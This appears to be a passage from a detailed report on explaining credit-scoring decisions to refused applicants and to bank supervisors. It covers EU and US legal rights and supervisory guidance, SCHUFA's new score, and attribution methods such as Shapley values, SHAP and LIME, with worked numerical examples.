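Some of the sixteen may have part of the rules in place. Spain had not approved its reform by the November date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). Austria applied its new consumer credit act from 20 November, according to the trade association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Germany applied its own act from the same date, though its parliament had passed it only in April, five months after the deadline (summarised in Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026). The German act also adds a section on scoring, § 37a, to the federal data protection law.

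The delay matters to applicants because, under long-standing CJEU case law, a consumer generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private lender, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. A refused applicant in Munich can ask for an explanation whenever the assessment involved software, while one in Madrid may have to rely on the GDPR and show that the score was decisive.

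### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classifies systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer of such a system to give the bank enough information to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying too heavily on its output, and override or stop it. The bank must assign competent staff to this oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

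Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act govern the relationship between developer and bank, so they give an applicant no right to an explanation. A bank that builds its own credit model has both roles. The act also makes special provision for financial institutions, because they already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance.

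Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide such a right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation.

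This is probably right for an ordinary consumer loan, but not for all credit. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for the business is not a consumer under the directive, and most home loans fall under a separate directive. The plumber can use the GDPR if the score determined the outcome, but if a loan officer made a real decision and treated the score as one consideration among several, Article 86 may be the only source of an explanation. The words "to the extent" also suggest comparing the two rights piece by piece. "Main elements of the decision" could include a bank's lending policy, such as a ceiling on loans to one industry, that is unrelated to the borrower's creditworthiness.

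### What Jansen could ask for

The three laws treat Jansen's two predictions very differently. The table assumes that the directive is fully in force in the Netherlands, where the lender is based.

| | Credit model: 3% risk of default | Workflow model: 0.70 chance of cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explanation if the model decided alone or the bank drew strongly on it | Explanation only if the bank acts on the prediction without a person and this affects Jansen significantly |
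| Consumer credit directive | Explanation and review on request, even though Jansen passed | No right, since the prediction does not assess creditworthiness |
| AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk, since the act's list covers creditworthiness and not the course of a case |

The GDPR's definition of profiling covers the workflow model because it includes predictions of a person's behaviour, such as failing to return a signed offer. Whether not getting a phone call affects Jansen "significantly" is more doubtful, because Jansen still has the offer and can sign it. The answer would change if the bank set aside a complete application because of its place in the queue. The bank would then have to explain the workflow model's result, not the credit model's, as it probably would in a US notice.

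### The demand for justification

A bank can give an applicant an accurate list of the factors behind a refusal without showing that the refusal was right. Górski uses this gap to argue against explaining decisions by listing factors. Methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score each input's contribution to the result, describe how a model reached its output, whereas a justification gives reasons why the outcome is right. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the two as the context of discovery and the context of justification.

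Górski compares the bank to a court. The parties to a case expect the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not a description of the judge's neural activity. A judge who consulted an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and a bank that buys a score from an agency should not be able to justify a refusal just by citing the agency. On this view, the right to contest a refusal is useless if the applicant has nothing to argue against. Górski reads "explanation" in Article 18(8) as including a justification, and uses the term "regulatory fiction" for a legal duty that banks can satisfy with technical output.

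The evidence for the practical half of this claim comes mainly from lawyers. In earlier studies, Górski and colleagues showed lawyers texts with the fragments most important to a model highlighted. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighted fragments, and tax lawyers found such output quite unlike the arguments they work with. This shows that raw output is a poor way to communicate, but the participants were not loan applicants and did not receive a plain-language counterfactual. Górski also warns that a global explanation can mislead in a single case.

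*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* weakened several of these complaints. Górski cites a 2023 Amsterdam court of appeal ruling as requiring only the general weights of the factors, but the CJEU has since held that the explanation must cover the individual result and that a formula is not enough.

The more serious reply is that people accept a judge's written reasons partly because they cannot examine the judge's thinking. A bank can rerun its model with different data as often as it likes, so it has less excuse for giving reasons that do not match what happened. A justification written afterwards can be well argued and have no connection with the refusal. CK was refused a phone contract because of an agency's assessment, and the same agency then gave her a reassuring account of her finances. The CJEU's requirement to explain what was "actually applied" rules out such an account.

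An accurate explanation also makes it possible to challenge a justification. The consumer credit directive sets standards for a proper refusal, such as limits on data and a test of likely repayment. Suppose a bank attributes a refusal to the applicant's irregular income, when the model lowered the score because of activity on a social network. The justification is then worthless, but only a technical explanation of the model reveals this. Górski partly accepts this point, allowing staff to use technical methods to find out what the model did as long as a person then turns the results into reasons the applicant can use. Górski is also developing a system in which a language model would write the justifications, with logical rules to keep it from inventing them.

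The applicant needs both an accurate explanation and a justification, and the explanation has to come first. The CJEU has not yet interpreted Article 18(8), so it is still unclear whether the article requires lenders to give a full legal justification. According to Górski, however, the Berlin data protection authority was the first to demand a justification for automated decisions.

### SCHUFA's new score

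After its defeat in court, SCHUFA replaced its score with one that people can work out by hand. According to BBVA's guide *The new SCHUFA score*, the agency introduced the new score on 17 March 2026 and cut the number of inputs from about 250 data points to twelve criteria. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion, and the points add up to a score between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies see the same number for the first time. A person with a score of 695 can see how many points each criterion contributed and which changes would have led to a different score.

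This satisfies much of what the CJEU asked for without any method for explaining a complex model. It is also a natural test of Górski's argument, because the technical explanation is complete and simple. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reports complaints that the federation collected from its advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts objected to his score of 695. A 22-year-old lost points for a short history that nobody of that age can avoid. Others lost points after switching to a cheaper provider or moving house, and one asked what their flat had to do with their finances. These people mostly understood which criterion had counted against them but disputed that it should count.

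Other complaints came from people who could not find out why their rating had fallen when SCHUFA changed systems, and who got only general replies when they asked. A twelve-line scorecard cannot explain why a score differs from an older one that worked differently. These cases are evidence that transparent scores can still seem unjustified, but vzbv picked out striking ones and says they do not show how common such problems are.

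The points also explain only SCHUFA's part of the decision. A bank usually combines the score with its own data, and the applicant cannot tell from the total where the bank set its limit or what else it considered. Many lenders do not use the new score yet. SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of the companies that had bought its older industry scores use the new one, and it expects about 50% by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they switch. Until a bank switches, an applicant may add up the twelve criteria correctly and get a score that the bank never used. The bank would still have to explain the older score it did use.

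## Interpretability: what banks must know about their own models

A refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision, but the bank needs to understand the model before it refuses anyone: which inputs drive the scores, for which kinds of applicant the model is unreliable, and whether it has picked up a pattern that will not last. For example, faulty training records might lead a credit model to mark down everyone who applies at night. A notice giving "time of application" as the reason for a refusal would then be accurate, but no bank that understood the model would have used it.

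Supervisors use the word "explainability" for both kinds of understanding. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises bank supervisors worldwide, collects the competing definitions. US agencies define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as enabling the people affected to understand how a result came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines it as how far someone can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could meet the OECD's definition by sending the applicant a good letter and still not meet the American one.

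### How a bank checks a model

US supervisors treat a bank's understanding of its own models as part of managing model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank acts on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the less detailed *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13.

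Its core is model validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, normally before the bank first uses it. Part of validation is assessing **conceptual soundness**, or whether the model makes sense as built. The validator examines the choice of data, the assumptions, the design and the developers' own tests. With a scorecard, the validator can do much of this from theory. For example, more debt relative to income should lower the score, and the validator can see on the card whether it does. A transformer has no table of points to check in this way. The agencies accept this, and write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than a review of the theory.

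The "or" in that sentence gives banks a lot of discretion. Benchmarking means comparing a model with a different one built for the same task, and it can miss faults that the two share. For example, comparing the perfect-scoring models of Velioglu and colleagues with one another would not have revealed their flaw, because all of them had the answer among their inputs. Benchmarking is better at showing whether a complex model is worth the trouble. After the researchers removed the answer from the inputs, a simple model did as well as the transformer, so a validator could reasonably ask why a bank would want the transformer.

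**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Jansen's estimated default risk of 3% cannot be checked from one loan, because Jansen will either repay or default. But among 1,000 borrowers with the same estimate, about 30 should default. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the count outside 20 to 40, so 60 defaults would mean that the model understates risk. The bank has to wait a year or more for this result, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A workflow model is easier to check, because most loan cases end within weeks. For both kinds of model, the analysis can reveal an error but not its cause, and the faulty models of Velioglu and colleagues would have scored perfectly on past data.

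The third component, ongoing monitoring, repeats such checks as customers, products and the economy change.

**Effective challenge** is the agencies' term for criticism that can lead to changes in a model. The critics must know enough to find faults, be independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get them fixed. A bank therefore lacks effective challenge if its validator can't stop a launch after discovering that the model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict, or if its independent review department has nobody who understands transformers.

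### What the new guidance asks of lenders

The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year and for their boards to approve model policies annually. The new guidance sets no timetable, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The bank matches its effort to the model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and on how much its output affects the bank's business. A credit model for a large loan portfolio is clearly material. A bank might class a workflow model that only suggests whom to phone as immaterial, and do little more than list and monitor it. If the bank later used the same predictions to decide which files its staff open at all, it would be extending the model beyond its original use. The agencies describe further analysis as sound practice in that case.

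The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, which is all it takes to apply a points-based scorecard, but designing a scorecard usually takes statistics. The agencies exclude rule-based software only if no such theory is behind its design, which suggests that most scorecards still count as models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, so banks no longer have more specific advice from the OCC.

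Many lenders buy their models. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. A bank can make that comparison without the vendor's help, but understanding the design is harder. A bank that cannot inspect the model may have to submit invented applicants that differ in a single input and compare their scores, if the vendor allows it.

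The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models. Smaller banks may face similar questions from state examiners. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

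None of this is binding. The agencies write that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. Commentators disagree about how much weight the guidance still carries. Sullivan & Cromwell expect banks to feel freer to depart from it for sound reasons. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 document was a rule despite its label. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge their models.

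For credit models, consumer law now imposes a firmer interpretability requirement than the guidance does. A bank can meet the guidance by validating a model through benchmarking and outcomes analysis alone, but these methods won't identify the factors behind a refusal, which the bank must describe accurately in an adverse action notice.

### When a credit model began as a generative one

In a footnote, the agencies extend the April guidance to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The guidance does not apply to generative AI, which produces new content such as text, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" in the same footnote, but they do not define any of these terms.

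A transformer that a bank trained only to output a probability of default falls under the guidance because it uses statistical methods to turn data into an estimate and does not generate content. The same is true of the workflow model in Jansen's case.

Suppose a US bank used a model like Nubank's nuFormer. Such a model first learns to predict the next item in customers' transaction histories. At that stage it is a generative model in the ordinary sense, because anyone who can run it can use it to generate a complete invented history by repeatedly predicting an item and adding it to the sequence. The bank then trains it on known repayments so that it outputs the chance of a late payment.

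A bank could argue that the result is still a generative model with a new last step. Most of its parameters were learned in the first stage, and the footnote excludes models by type, regardless of their use. The agencies' reason for the exclusion also partly applies, since lenders have much less experience with training on raw transactions than with scorecards.

The case for including the model in the guidance is stronger. The agencies define a model by what it does with its inputs, and this one now turns an applicant's history into a single estimate, which stays the same each time if the model's parameters are fixed. The guidance also covers models that a bank extends beyond their original use, which describes the second stage of training quite well. If a generative first stage were enough to exclude a model, a bank could exempt a credit model from the guidance by adding one, and the model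 would get less scrutiny even though it had become harder to understand. On this reading, the validator has to review both stages, including whose transactions the model learned from in the first.

Other designs are harder to classify. CADENCE forecasts a business's next transactions. A lender could use such a forecaster to generate 1,000 possible futures for a firm and calculate the share in which its account runs out of money. The result is a quantitative estimate, and banks have long used simulations to make such estimates, but the model produces it by generating transactions, so a literal reading of the footnote excludes the model. A language model that drafts loan memos is plainly outside the guidance, even if the loan officer relies on the memo more than on the score.

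Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April principles because definitive guidance could not keep up with the technology, and that banks must still address the risks. The gap has since narrowed for national banks. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (its new name for artificial intelligence), a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. In a footnote, the OCC repeats that the April principles apply to non-generative, non-agentic models and describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic ones.

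Under the OCC's framework, a bank may classify its systems by the consequences of failure, the authority it gives them and the degree of human oversight, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors in this classification, and adds that the framework creates no new requirements. An examiner at a national bank may therefore ask how well the bank can explain a system that helps to decide on loans, whether or not the system counts as generative. If it does, the more specific account of conceptual soundness does not apply, although examiners may still borrow from it.

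### Supervisors in other countries

Few supervisors have written rules on model risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed those of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (the 2011 version), and found only a couple that explicitly address explainability. The others require it implicitly, because bank boards can hardly challenge a model that nobody can describe to them, and developers cannot document a model's logic without knowing it.

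The PRA's 2023 principles require banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, notes on its blog that these principles still apply to generative systems and are now stronger than the American guidance in that area. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, went further in its draft guideline E-23, which required validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand the model. The final version takes effect in May 2027. According to *Explainability of an AI system* (Gilliéron, 2025), the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024. FINMA is concerned that nobody can critically assess a result that they cannot understand or reproduce.

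Banks in the European Union must satisfy both banking law and the AI Act. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the two, focusing on credit scoring, and found no significant contradictions. However, a bank in good standing with its supervisor does not automatically comply with the AI Act. Following existing rules counts toward some of the act's duties, but Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the EBA found no such relief for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity. Data governance may be the hardest of these, as Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Central Bank has found only a few banks that effectively adapt their data standards to AI models.

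Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may have to accept some loss of explainability in return for better predictions, provided banks assess the risks and add safeguards. They would be stricter where a bank uses a model to calculate the capital it must hold. Supervisors could confine complex models to certain kinds of loan, or set a minimum for the calculated capital. The argument for this trade is that a more accurate model also protects the bank and its customers, but a model that nobody understands can underprice risk for years before the losses appear.

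The accuracy a bank loses by choosing a simple model varies from task to task. On the Dutch logs a simple model lost none, while at Nubank the transformer improved predictions enough for the bank to adopt it. A supervisor should therefore want to see the simple model's result before accepting a less explainable one. Explanation methods do not remove the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because they have faults of their own. GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, a summary of the paper, lists among these faults that explanations can be inaccurate, can change greatly after small changes in the data, and cannot be checked against a known correct explanation.

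### Global or local

These demands call for different kinds of explanation.

| Demand | Explanation needed |
|---|---|
| Reasons for a refused applicant | Local |
| Conceptual soundness | Global: which inputs matter, and in which direction, over thousands of cases |
| Outcomes analysis | None to detect an error; local ones to investigate the worst misses |
| Ongoing monitoring | Global, repeated over time |
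| Questions from staff about a result that looks wrong | Local |
| Understanding a vendor's model | Global, from the vendor or from the bank's own tests |
| Human oversight under the AI Act | Global for the model's limits, local for the decision to override it |

Averaging local explanations can give a misleading global one. Suppose repeated calls raise the predicted chance of cancellation by 0.10 in half of all cases and lower it by 0.10 in the other half. The average effect is zero, and a validator who saw only that figure would conclude the model ignores calls. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, is 0.10. From this the validator can tell that calls matter, but not that they raise the prediction in some cases and lower it in others. To find that out, the validator has to look at groups of cases, such as those with small loans and those with large ones.

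Monitoring also requires a method that ranks inputs the same way when nothing has changed. If the number of calls was the most important input in March and the fifth most important in September, customers may have changed their behaviour, or the bank may have changed its procedures. But an unstable method could produce the same shift without any such change.

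## Attribution: dividing a credit score among an applicant's characteristics

Listing the principal reasons in a notice and ranking a model's inputs during validation both require knowing how much each characteristic contributed to a score. An attribution method calculates these contributions. In additive attribution, the contributions sum to the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

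A points-based scorecard already divides a score among an applicant's characteristics. The refused applicant with 75 points fell short of the average near the pass mark by 25, 20 and 2 points on three characteristics, and these shortfalls add up to the whole gap of 47.

For models in general, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the explanation as a small model of its own:

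g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if a characteristic is present and 0 if absent, φ₀ is the score with no characteristics present, and each other φ is one characteristic's contribution.

Credit models usually add up effects on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 25% has log-odds of −1.10. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 50% to 73%, but a risk of 1.6% only to 4.2%. If a model sums separate effects on this scale, each characteristic contributes its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Dividing the score is harder when the effect of one characteristic depends on another.

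### Deriving the Shapley value

Suppose a credit model gives these risks to four profiles, where the reference is a typical approved customer:

| Profile | Log-odds | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Reference with the applicant's short history | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Reference with the applicant's high card use | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Applicant, with both | −0.5 | 37.8% |

The gap to explain is 3.5. If we change the history first and the card use second, history accounts for 0.5 and card use for 3.0. In the other order, card use accounts for 1.0 and history for 2.5. We have no reason to prefer either order, so the natural solution is to average the two results. History then gets 1.5 and card use 2.0, which again add up to 3.5.

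The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the general rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Let N be the set of M characteristics and v(S) the score when only those in the set S are present. The Shapley value of characteristic i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds when the characteristics in S are already there. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those characteristics come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the ones before it, (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after it, and M! orders in total. With three characteristics, the weights are 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last.

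Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The contributions add up to the score. A characteristic that is missing from the case gets zero. If a developer changes the model so that a characteristic adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that an older method for decision trees lacks the third property because it uses only the order in which the tree tests the inputs. When an outcome required several conditions at once, the method gave much less credit to conditions near the top of the tree than to those near the bottom, although all were equally necessary.

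### What it means for a characteristic to be absent

A model needs a value for every input, so an absent input must be given a substitute value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare three ways of doing this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The single-reference version takes the value from one chosen record. The interventional version averages over the values of many reference cases, regardless of the applicant's other characteristics. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the characteristics already present. The interventional and conditional versions agree if the inputs are independent, but many inputs in credit records are related.

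Suppose a missed payment always appears in both the bank's ledger and the credit bureau's file, and half of all applicants have one. The model adds 2 to the score for the ledger entry and ignores the bureau entry, so an applicant with a missed payment scores 2, against an average of 1. The interventional version assigns the whole difference of 1 to the ledger entry and nothing to the bureau entry. In the conditional version, knowing only about the bureau entry raises the expected score from 1 to 2, because the ledger entry must also exist, and each input gets 0.5. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), an introductory guide, treats this as a serious fault because an input the model does not need can gain credit through correlation.

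To calculate the interventional version, the bank must score people who have a ledger entry but no bureau entry. No such people exist, so the model's output for them may be meaningless.

The proof that Shapley values are unique applies only after someone has chosen what it means for a characteristic to be absent. Two lenders who define absence differently could both use Shapley values on the same model and applicant and report different reasons. *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), by Zest AI, which sells credit models to lenders, calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain such models. That is a vendor's claim for its own method, and it leaves out the choice of definition.

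### How SHAP and LIME calculate contributions

SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the characteristics in S, which is the conditional version. This is hard to calculate, so in practice SHAP often assumes that the inputs are independent and averages over past cases, which gives the interventional version. Even then, there are 2^M sets to evaluate for M inputs, or more than a million for 20 inputs.

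Kernel SHAP, a variant for any kind of model, evaluates only a sample of the sets. It fits a linear regression in which each set is a data point, the model's output is the value to predict, and the coefficients are the estimated contributions. For a set of size s, the weight in the regression is

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four inputs, sets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and sets of two get 0.125. The nearly empty and nearly full sets count most because they show most directly what one input does by itself, or what its removal does to an otherwise complete record. With these weights and all the sets, the regression gives exact Shapley values. With a sample, it gives estimates that contain random error.

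Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found an exact method for decision-tree models that avoids sampling. They calculated that, for one medical dataset, sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for basic explanations and more than three years for the contributions of pairs of inputs. Their method relies on the structure of trees, so it does not work for transformers.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also fits a linear model, but uses it to approximate the credit model's behaviour close to the case in question. LIME creates variants of the case by randomly removing parts of it, runs the credit model on each, and gives a variant at distance D the weight exp(−D²/σ²), so that near variants count most. It then selects a few inputs, as many as a reader can take in, and fits a linear model to those alone, whose coefficients are the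 explanation. The user sets the number of inputs and the width σ, and the contributions need not add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, although LIME with the weights described earlier in this section does.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly curved even near the case. A linear explanation can also miss the reason for a refusal. Suppose that late payments raise the predicted risk up to the fourth and make no difference after that. For an applicant with eight, a linear model fitted closely around the application would show almost no effect from late payments, because seven or nine would give the same score. Yet the late payments may be the main reason this applicant scores worse than anyone the bank approves. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining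 Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, reject LIME for refusals because the refused and the approved applicant can be too far apart for one linear model to fit both.

### From single applicants to a global ranking

Analysts usually rank inputs over a whole portfolio by averaging the absolute value of each input's contribution across thousands of cases.

An average that keeps the signs lets opposite effects cancel, and it can also hide inputs that matter greatly to a few people. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records in which they knew each person's true risk. Their model used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and their simulated lender refused the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants in each of five runs, they took the gap in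 log-odds between the refused applicants and those who narrowly passed, and divided it among the inputs. The gap averaged 1.48.

| Group of characteristics | Mean contribution | Share of refused applicants for whom it was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.85 | 57% |
| Revolving credit (limit, balance, use) | 0.42 | 26% |
| Recent applications for credit | 0.15 | 7% |
| Public record | 0.05 | 6% |
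| Instalment debt | 0.03 | 0% |
| Age of the credit file | −0.02 | 5% |

File age comes last in this ranking, with a mean just below zero, but it was the leading factor for one refused applicant in twenty. A validator who dropped it from the list of possible reasons because of its average would make those applicants' notices wrong. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues prefer to plot the contributions for every case. In their medical data, this revealed rare conditions with a large effect on the risk of death. They also divided a hospital model's error, rather than its output, among the inputs to find which ones were making the model worse over time. A bank could do the same in its monitoring.

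### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, developed a procedure for turning Shapley values into the reasons given in a denial notice. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on it. The researchers demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, using a neural network that predicted default within 18 months from ten inputs. In their example, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%.

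The method first groups related inputs into five factors. Two counts of credit inquiries, for example, become one factor, and three measures of late payment become another. The inputs in a group change from the reference values to the applicant's values together, so the model has to score fewer impossible combinations. Grouping also keeps the notice from listing the same weakness several times. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 85.8%, the four largest contributions before grouping were accounts 30 days late, the amount past due, credit age and accounts 60 days late, so three of the four reasons would have been about late payment.

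Next, the bank picks a reference profile that it would approve. Nair and colleagues set every input at its 75th percentile, which gave a low predicted risk of 1.6%.

The third step uses baseline Shapley, the single-reference version of the Shapley value, to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The bank scores every combination in which each factor comes from either the applicant or the reference. Five factors require 2⁵ = 32 scores, while the ten separate inputs would require 1,024. The result is exact for the chosen reference because the method needs no sampling or averaging over past customers.

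| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Use of credit limits | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Total gap to the reference | 3.242 | 5.915 |

Finally, the bank reports the largest contributions. The first applicant's notice would list credit age and the number of inquiries, and the second's would list late payments and credit age.

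Nair and colleagues set conditions for the model itself. They constrained theirs so that, for example, an extra late payment could never lower the predicted risk, since no bank could sensibly explain a refusal based on the opposite relationship. The constraint did not reduce performance here, as the AUC on new cases was 0.797 with it and 0.787 without it. They also object to models whose predictions change in jumps, such as gradient-boosted trees, because two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a jump. Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo team, has since applied baseline Shapley to such trees in the 2026 study, so the objection evidently does not rule them out in practice.

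### Factors that matter only together

Averaging over the orders in which characteristics are added splits a joint effect evenly between its two causes, which can leave both off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The even split credits short history and high card use with 2 each, so both rank below delinquency and recent inquiries.

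History adds nothing in the half of all orders where it comes before card use, and 4 in the half where it comes after. History and card use therefore each have a Shapley value of 2. Delinquency stays at 3 and inquiries at 2.5, so the four values add up to 9.5, the whole gap. A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

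Suppose this applicant needs a reduction of 6 to be approved. Fixing both listed factors would give a reduction of only 5.5, so the applicant would be refused again. Lowering card use and correcting the delinquency record would have given a reduction of 7, which is enough for approval.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix the problem in this example, but it fails in the opposite case, which Shanklin and colleagues also describe. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if either the history is short or the card use is high. An applicant with both problems gains nothing by fixing only one, so this ranking gives both factors a value of zero. Shapley values give them 2 each, as before.

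| | Penalty only if both are present | Penalty if either is present |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Effect of correcting one factor | −4 | 0 |
| Effect of correcting both | −4 | −4 |

Both applicants thus get the same two numbers, though one needs to fix only one thing and the other must fix both. The interaction values of Lundberg, Erion and colleagues distinguish the two cases by giving each pair of inputs its own contribution. In the left-hand case, neither factor has an effect of its own and the pair contributes 4. In the right-hand case, each factor contributes 4 and the pair contributes −4. Bank staff could use these values to spot refusals where the ordinary ranking is misleading.

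The counterexample no longer works if the notice can list all four reasons, although it is easy to recreate in a model with more factors. The bank could also group history and card use into one factor, which would get the full 4 and come first on the list. It would then need a name for the combined factor that is more informative than "credit references", the wording an appeals court rejected in *Fischl*.

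### The choice of reference

Baseline Shapley can use any approved profile as its reference, and Nair and colleagues leave the choice to the lender. Banks commonly use values at or near the best possible, but Nair and colleagues consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The nearest profile that the model would approve helps the applicant most, because it shows the smallest change that would lead to approval. But the model's approval boundary is itself an estimate, and a reference that differs for every customer is harder to justify. A lender can also limit the search to changes the applicant could actually make.

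In their illustration, the applicant with a 29.4% risk has log-odds of −0.88, the cutoff is −1.10, and the reference is −4.12. Reducing the applicant's log-odds by 0.22 would have been enough for approval, but the procedure divides the whole gap between the applicant and the reference. About 93% of that gap lies below the cutoff, where the bank would have approved the loan. The reasons in the notice therefore mostly explain why the applicant is riskier than the reference rather than why the bank denied the loan.

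A reference close to the cutoff avoids this, but someone still has to choose which applicants near the cutoff to use. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log-odds. They picked the 50 either at random or by taking those whom the model's trees sorted most similarly to the refused applicant. Switching methods changed the leading factor for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors had a much smaller effect. Replacing the trained model with the formula that had generated the true risks, while keeping the same references, changed the leading factor for only about 7%.

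The most pronounced of these cases involves an applicant who had one account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a card limit of about $31,000.

| | Random narrow passes | Most similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use in the reference group | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a payment 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
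| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

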